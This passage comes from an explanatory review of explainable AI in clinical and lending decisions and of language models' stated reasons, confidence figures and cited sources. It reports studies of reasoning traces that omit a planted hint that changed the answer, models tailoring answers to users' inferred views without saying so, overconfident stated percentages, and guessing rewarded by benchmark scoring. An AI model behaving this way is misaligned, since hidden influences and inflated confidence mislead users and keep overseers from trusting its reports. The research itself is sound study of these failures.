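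A counsellor might therefore feel surer about one of two people with the same predicted risk just because the explanation sounded familiar. If she then gave that person the last place on a training course, the explanation would have affected who got the place without making the prediction more accurate. The experiment did not measure whether this happened, or whether the counsellors' assessments were correct. With only three centres in each group, other differences between the centres could also have influenced the result.

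### Feeling helped and deciding better

These studies can't all answer the same question, because they measured different things:

| Study | Main outcomes measured |
|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues (2023) | Accuracy, including over-reliance on a biased model |
| Bansal and colleagues | Accuracy, over-reliance and satisfaction |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Performance, mostly accuracy or quality |
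| Spitzer and colleagues | Accuracy, over-reliance and satisfaction |
| Chanda and colleagues | Accuracy and over-reliance |
| Kalff and Simbeck | Satisfaction, trust and understanding |
| Wan and colleagues | Confidence in the final assessment |

In studies that measured both, satisfaction predicted accuracy poorly. For beer reviews, 70% of Bansal's participants who saw explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate. The accuracy of Spitzer's radiologists differed between formats, but they found all the formats about equally helpful.

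Trust is also hard to interpret. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians trusted the AI less after seeing it explain incorrect advice, which is what a good explanation should lead them to do. Only five of the 45 studies measured clinicians' attitudes, their use of the advice and their performance together.

### When explanations help

According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when they make verifying an answer easier than accepting it blindly.

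Suppose a loan officer's time costs the bank $1 a minute, the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and each undetected mistake costs $300. A check that catches every mistake saves an average of 0.05 × $300 = $15 per case. If the check takes 20 minutes, it costs $20, so the officer might reasonably accept the model's answer without checking. If an explanation directs her to the relevant line of a payslip and cuts the check to five minutes, the check costs $5 and is worthwhile.

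Many explanations don't make checking easier. A SHAP value of 0.25 for low income shows how much the income figure affected the score, but the officer still has to find out whether the figure is right. Jabbour's heatmaps had the same limitation, since a clinician who doubted a diagnosis still had to read the X-ray and the patient's history herself. A heatmap that pointed to a visible fracture would be more useful because she could look at the spot and decide whether the bone was fractured.

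A check must be reliable as well as easy. Chanda's physicians could read the cited passage quickly, but a passage can seem to support an answer that doesn't fit the patient.

The effect of explanations also depends on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained little. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which explanations made laypeople defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both results would make sense if people with less knowledge are easier to persuade, because they would then gain more when the AI is right and lose more when it is wrong.

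Experts may benefit most from explanations when the AI is unsure. Jackson and colleagues report one study in which explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not other clinicians. An expert can compare the stated reasons with her own knowledge, but a beginner may not know enough to do this.

Jackson and colleagues also found some evidence that local explanations, which cover a particular case, work better than global ones. One study found higher performance with local explanations, and another found more agreement with the AI. However, the review describes global explanations as covering a model's architecture and overall performance, neither of which is the rule the model follows. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether a doctor would benefit from a short, accurate description of how the model treats patients.

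### Validation or explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions to clinicians or patients. A heatmap may show which part of an image influenced a model, but a person has to guess which feature there mattered, and people tend to assume it was the one they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather have hospitals rely on thorough validation, testing whether a model works on varied groups of patients. They still consider explanations useful to developers looking for faults.

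The trial with the biased model supports their view. Heatmaps did not protect clinicians from a model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80, but testing the model separately on those patients would probably have exposed the problem before anyone used it. Jabbour recommended validating models carefully to find biased behaviour before hospitals adopt them.

Information about a model's performance may also be as useful to clinicians as an explanation. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed strep throat with an AI's advice and saw either the AI's performance characteristics, the contribution of each feature, or similar examples. All three groups detected 60% to 62% of true cases on average. The experiment can't show whether any of this information was better than none, but explaining the individual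 case had no apparent advantage over describing the AI's performance.

One reply is that validation can miss a fault if the test data share it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, with a visit from a priest as one of its strong predictors. The model could do well in any hospital where priests visit dying patients, and then fail if the pattern of visits changed. People found the problem by looking at which features the model used.

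This is a good argument for examining models, but not necessarily for explaining each prediction to a doctor. Developers and clinicians can look for such predictors before the hospital uses the model, which is the role Ghassemi and colleagues would keep for explanations. This kind of check is also closer to functional transparency than a heatmap is, because it concerns what the model relies on across all its patients.

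Another reply is that validation describes a model's average performance, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. A model that is right for 95% of patients may still have missed something obvious in the one she is treating. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore recommends explanations that identify the evidence for a result, say how uncertain it is and relate it to her decision. For example, an explanation that locates a suspicious patch of tissue during an examination lets the doctor look again at once. This reply seems right when she can check the evidence herself, but otherwise Ghassemi's objection still applies.

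The disagreement narrows if hospitals test explanations as carefully as they test predictions, but so far they have little evidence about explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for imaging at the patient's side. Fifteen did not mention explainability, and none tested whether clinicians understood an explanation or whether it changed their decisions.

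*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* calls for trials that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and an uncertainty estimate. Another group could receive false explanations, much as drug trials use placebos. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers did this on a small scale, shuffling the reasons given for an insulin dose in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If doctors decide equally well with real and shuffled reasons, the content of the explanation isn't helping them.

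## Explanations and confidence reported by language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can explain their answers in words without a separate method such as SHAP. A single reply can include an answer, the reasons for it, a confidence percentage and links to sources. Such a reply is easy to read, but the model generates the reasons and the percentage the same way it generates the answer, so they can be wrong too.

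Suppose a woman who takes a drug for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller for a week. She mentions that her brother, a nurse, thinks it's fine. The chatbot replies that she can, because short courses carry little risk. It reports 95% confidence and links to a hospital's web page.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests can lead to different conclusions.

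*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. On the faithful route, the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. On the other, the model draws on the question directly while it writes the answer, so a detail can influence the answer without passing through the reasoning. For example, the brother's opinion might lead the chatbot to say yes while its trace mentions only short courses and low risk. The trace would sound plausible because the model has learned from a great deal of text how people justify such advice. It might even be medically correct, but it would omit the opinion that changed the answer.

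The usual test plants a hint and looks for it in the trace. Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that option.
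4. Check whether the trace acknowledges relying on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the cases from step 3 that pass step 4. In a 2025 study that Young describes, it was 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In his own test it averaged 69.7% over 10,276 cases, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference, but the type of hint made a large one:

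| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| A data label marks this option as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The 2025 and 2026 figures don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the newer test, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rate depends heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. For the professor hint, it was 53.9% in the table, where another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the traces, and 97.3% under a second procedure that passed any trace containing certain phrases about the professor.

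People who read only the final answer are even less likely to see the hint mentioned. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The brother's remark might lead the model to look for arguments in favour of the painkiller, and those arguments might then determine the answer. The trace would omit what prompted the search, but it would not be a fabrication. This objection seems right. A low score in the hint test shows that traces omit influences, but showing that the written reasoning has no effect on the answer would require a different test.

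Material that a model retrieves can also influence it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models tasks such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues to the user's views. The clues were either in the user's message or in material the model had apparently looked up, such as emails or browsing history. Some stated the user's views outright, and others implied them.

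The researchers took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, this rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the clue came from retrieved material, and it was also lower when the models had to infer the user's views. Part of the gap may be harmless, because each task came in versions with opposing views and some answers could match by coincidence. In those cases, a trace that mentioned no tailoring would be accurate. Coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches if models used retrieved clues less.

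Someone who wants to predict a model's behavior can test an explanation by changing the question. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b". It had relied on the range suggested by the original names instead of working through the arithmetic.

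This finding provides a little functional transparency, because it also predicts errors in other scripts with misleading names. The woman could try a crude version of the test by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning her brother. But chatbots' answers vary at random, so a single changed answer would prove little, which is why the researchers collected 30 responses to each version.

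### Three measures of confidence

There are three common ways to get a confidence score from a language model:

- **Token probability.** A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, a common score is their geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Another version asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the word "True".
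- **Agreement.** Someone asks the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten answers are yes, the score for yes is 70%.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number or a phrase, such as the 95% in the reply about the painkiller.

Token probability depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, scored identical answers from five small models in different contexts. The average score was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. The context also affected how the answers ranked, with correct answers outscoring wrong ones 57% of the time in the first context and 76% in the second (chance would be 50%). Stated confidence ranked the correct answer higher 70% of the time, so whether it did better than token probability depended on the scoring context, which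 some papers don't report.

Asking a language model the same question several times exposes some guesses, because the answers differ. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. But a model can also repeat a mistake, much as an ensemble of networks can agree on a wrong prediction. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts.

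*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three measures for an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31), followed by stated confidence (0.21) and the probability of "True" (0.19). With so few questions, this ranking could be due to chance. None of the measures was reliable enough to use alone in deciding when the model should withhold an answer.

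### How well calibrated current models are

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy and expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for 14 models. These are five of them:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 6.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 6.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 8.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 19.8 points |
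| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34.4 points |

A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

Calibration can be much worse on other tasks. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), the stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98%, but its answers were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident in a version that buried the evidence.

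The largest gap between a model's stated confidence and its results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled about 10% of them. The design probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because a model that picks problems by its own estimates tends to pick ones it has overrated. A user who lets a chatbot choose which tasks to take on would face the same problem.

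*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a more accurate model can look better calibrated without reporting its confidence any more carefully. If two models state 100% confidence in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their calibration errors are 10 and 40 points. When the researchers compared models only on questions that both had got right or both had got wrong, or adjusted for accuracy in other ways, the ranking often reversed. Some of the difference between the top and bottom of the table above may therefore reflect accuracy.

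Training can improve calibration. One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reduced the error of stated confidence, averaged over repeated answers, from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar kinds, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which was still slightly higher than the original model's error on familiar ones.

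### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that training and grading reward guessing. In its initial training, a model is fitted to a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. The researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this training.

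Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know", but the tests that developers compete on discourage this. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine give credit for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose an average of one point by answering (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% likely to be right would gain half a point.

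This argument explains guessing better than it explains exaggerated percentages. On an ordinary test, a model could guess the date, say it was only 20% sure, and still get full credit if it was right. The test therefore gives it no incentive to either report an honest percentage or inflate one. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, may contribute to the exaggeration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before that stage and less so afterwards.

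### What readers infer from an answer

Most users never see token probabilities and have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well users do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In two experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with short explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct.

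Token probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' normal explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time, and on multiple-choice questions they overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In the second experiment, the models' explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure". The researchers then selected the responses in which this wording matched the token probability. With these responses, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct, so part of the problem was that the ordinary wording left out information the model contained. Their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate, because few of them knew enough to correct the model. Zhang,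 Liao and Bellamy's experiment on predicting incomes had the same difficulty.

The models in these experiments are now old, and they wrote their explanations after choosing an answer. Readers might do better with a current reasoning model, but they would still need a way to tell a sound explanation from a merely fluent one.

### How chatbots display sources

A link lets readers check an answer against something the model didn't write. He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, studied how the display of links affects what people do with them. They asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with it and cite at least four sources. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four layouts:

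| Layout | Where the source details appeared | Times participants opened a source | Citations in the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Hover card | In a pop-up over the citation | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Footer | Below each reply | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Sidebar | Beside the citation | 2.6 | 5.5 |

In every group, the average participant cited more sources than they opened. People who saw hover cards cited more than four times as many sources as they opened, so they must have relied mostly on the title and short extract in the pop-up. The layout had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they found it.

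Compared with the collapsible list, the sidebar was associated with higher critical-thinking scores for essays when the chatbot gave many citations and lower scores when it gave few. Based on the rounded figures, the crossover was at about 18 citations over the whole conversation, and participants saw about 26 on average. He and Liu suggest that a permanent list saves people from having to remember the evidence.

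That result is tentative. A language model scored the essays, and the number of citations depended on the conversation instead of being assigned at random. The experiment had no comparison group without sources. It also did not test whether people noticed when a source failed to support the chatbot's claim, which a patient would most need to notice.

### What a system card adds

AI companies also publish system cards, which resemble model cards but cover a whole AI system, such as a chatbot. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026) reports a survey of 400 users, developers and policymakers in which only 32% of users had ever opened a model card. Users most valued sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system was.

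Even a careful reader learns little about a single answer from a model card. If the card reports that the system got 90% of medical test questions right, she still can't tell whether its answer to her question is right, or whether her question resembles the test questions. A calibration table in the card could help her interpret the confidence stated with an answer. If the table showed that answers with a stated confidence of 95% had been right 80% of the time on similar questions, she would know to treat the 95% as roughly 80%.

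### Judging the answer about the painkiller

For the woman with high blood pressure, each part of the reply supports a limited conclusion:

| Part of the reply | What she can do with it | What she can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Ask a pharmacist whether they are true and apply to her | That they produced the answer, and her brother's opinion didn't |
| "95%" | Compare it with the system's record, if the company publishes one | That 95 of 100 such answers are right |
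| Link | Read whether the page covers her drug and her state of health | That the page supports the answer, unless she reads it |
| System card | Learn how the system performed on tests | That this particular answer is right |

An explanation, a confidence figure and a cited source can also make one another look stronger than they are. A model that is wrong may give a fluent argument, a high percentage and a link to a respectable source, all for the same mistake. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, even physicians often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one.

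*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a medical answer can be complete and correct even if the stated reasoning did not cause it. This may not matter to the woman. If a pharmacist confirms that the reasons are true and cover her drug, dose and kidneys, she can rely on them however the chatbot arrived at its answer. Faithfulness matters more to the company that runs the chatbot. A model that changes its answers to match relatives' opinions could give other patients dangerous advice, and the company can't find this fault by checking whether each stated reason is true.

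Even if the 95% were perfectly calibrated, one in 20 such answers would be wrong. Some blood pressure drugs can damage the kidneys when taken with common painkillers, and asking a pharmacist takes a few minutes, so she should ask before taking the first tablet.
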